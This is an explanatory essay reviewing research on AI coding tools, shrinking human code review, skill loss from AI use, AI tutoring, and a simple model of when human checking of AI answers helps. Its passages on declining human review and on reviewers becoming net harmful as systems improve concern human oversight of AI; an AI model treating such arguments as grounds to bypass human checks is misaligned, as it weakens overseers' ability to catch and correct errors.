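### What happened when programmers doubled their output

Software development gives the best evidence on how much people gain from improving tools, but early results disagreed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers and found that those with AI code completion finished 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up, but many developers didn't want to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

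*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company for 28 months. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before merging it. The company paid for AI tools and set no limit on their use.

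Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. This is smaller because it compares developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month. Output rose by only about 12% when developers started using AI, then kept growing as they used it more. Adoption raised output by about 44% in newer parts of the code. The estimated gain in older parts was only 12%, and was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

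This is fast growth for people, far faster than schooling or genetics could produce. But METR's longest time horizon rose from 3 hours to 12 between August 2025 and February 2026. Time horizons and developers' output are measured in different units, so nobody can calculate how far the developers fell behind, but they clearly did not quadruple their output in those six months.

The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with:

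| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and the company met the extra demand with automated review and quick approvals.

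A similar pattern may be developing in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes that did. This gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how colleagues treat AI-written code. However, the review rate for people running fleets of agents fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

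### From more code to more software

Writing more code doesn't produce the same increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of code completion, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

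| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An increase of 180% in commits therefore became an increase of only 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which AI output and human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights is

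*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the code AI helps to write, *H* is the human effort of reviewing and releasing it, and *Y* is finished software. All three start at 1. Doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%. Doubling both *X* and *H* doubles *Y*.

Software users also have limited attention. Developers released more new apps on most of the four marketplaces in the study, but total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need time to find them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for themselves. The constraint could also weaken as AI takes over more of the later stages.

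That is already happening at He and colleagues' company. Although people reviewed code changes less often and less thoroughly, the share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, so some of the old reviewing may have added little. But undone changes are a crude measure of quality, and code that works today can still be hard to understand in two years.

### What tools do to unaided memory and skill

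Heavy use of AI could also change what people can do without it. Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner reported an early sign of this in 2011, when people in their experiments remembered less of what they typed if they expected a computer to save it. The four experiments had 28 to 60 participants each. In 2018, a large replication project failed to reproduce the first, which tested whether hard questions make people think of computers. Schooler and Storm (2021) did reproduce the effect of saving on memory, but only when participants had reason to believe the saving would work.

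Forgetting a saved fact is often sensible because it leaves more attention for other things, but losing a skill is more worrying. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

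The study wasn't randomised, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the decline. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials with 18,232 patients and found that doctors did better when using AI, with detection rates of 44.0% compared with 35.9% without it. If both findings are right, doctors become more dependent on AI as it improves their results, because using it makes them worse at working without it.

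AI tools can hinder learning. In an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without, and weren't significantly faster. In a trial with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary access to GPT-4 improved mathematics practice results by 48%, but students then did 17% worse than the control group in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and didn't significantly lower exam results.

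AI can also teach people effectively. Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared a carefully designed AI tutor with an active-learning class for 194 physics students at Harvard. Students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time, though the trial covered only two lessons. Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players and found that the players made better and more original decisions after superhuman Go programs appeared.

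People's unaided cognition can improve or decline, depending on whether they use AI to practise or to avoid practising. Better teaching would improve it, but there is no sign yet of gains that double every few months.

### When a person still adds something

Whether it helps to have a person check an AI system's answers depends on how good the system already is. Suppose the system is right with probability *a*. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes but spoils a share *f* of its correct answers. The team's accuracy is

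*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*,

so checking improves accuracy only if *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*). A reviewer who corrects 30% of mistakes and spoils 5% of correct answers would have these results:

| AI alone | AI with the reviewer |
|---|---|
| 70% | 75.5% |
| 90% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 94.4% |

The reviewer's skill is the same in each row, but the review goes from useful to harmful as the system improves. At that point, the objection that people can use the same tools is weak, because the reviewer adds delay without improving accuracy. If the system takes 10 minutes and the review takes an hour, a competitor who drops the review finishes seven times as fast. A company can reduce the problem by having people check only doubtful or dangerous cases, as in the Swedish screening trial, but then people do less of the work.

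The objection is much stronger when the person has information the system lacks. A nurse may know that a patient doesn't take her tablets, and a sales manager may know that a customer is about to cancel. This information becomes more valuable with a more capable model, which can do more with it. The person's advantage lasts until the system can get the information itself, and that may depend more on permission and record-keeping than on intelligence.

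People are also still useful for judging results where success is hard to define. For example, mathematicians have to decide whether a computer-checked proof answers the original question. Models could get better at this too, and the human reviewer's advantage would then shrink, as it did in chess.

Choosing goals is different because the person is not trying to match a correct answer. An AI system might perfectly predict which of two treatments a patient would prefer, and she could still change her mind. She can have the final say without keeping pace with the system, but she needs enough time and understanding to make the decision.
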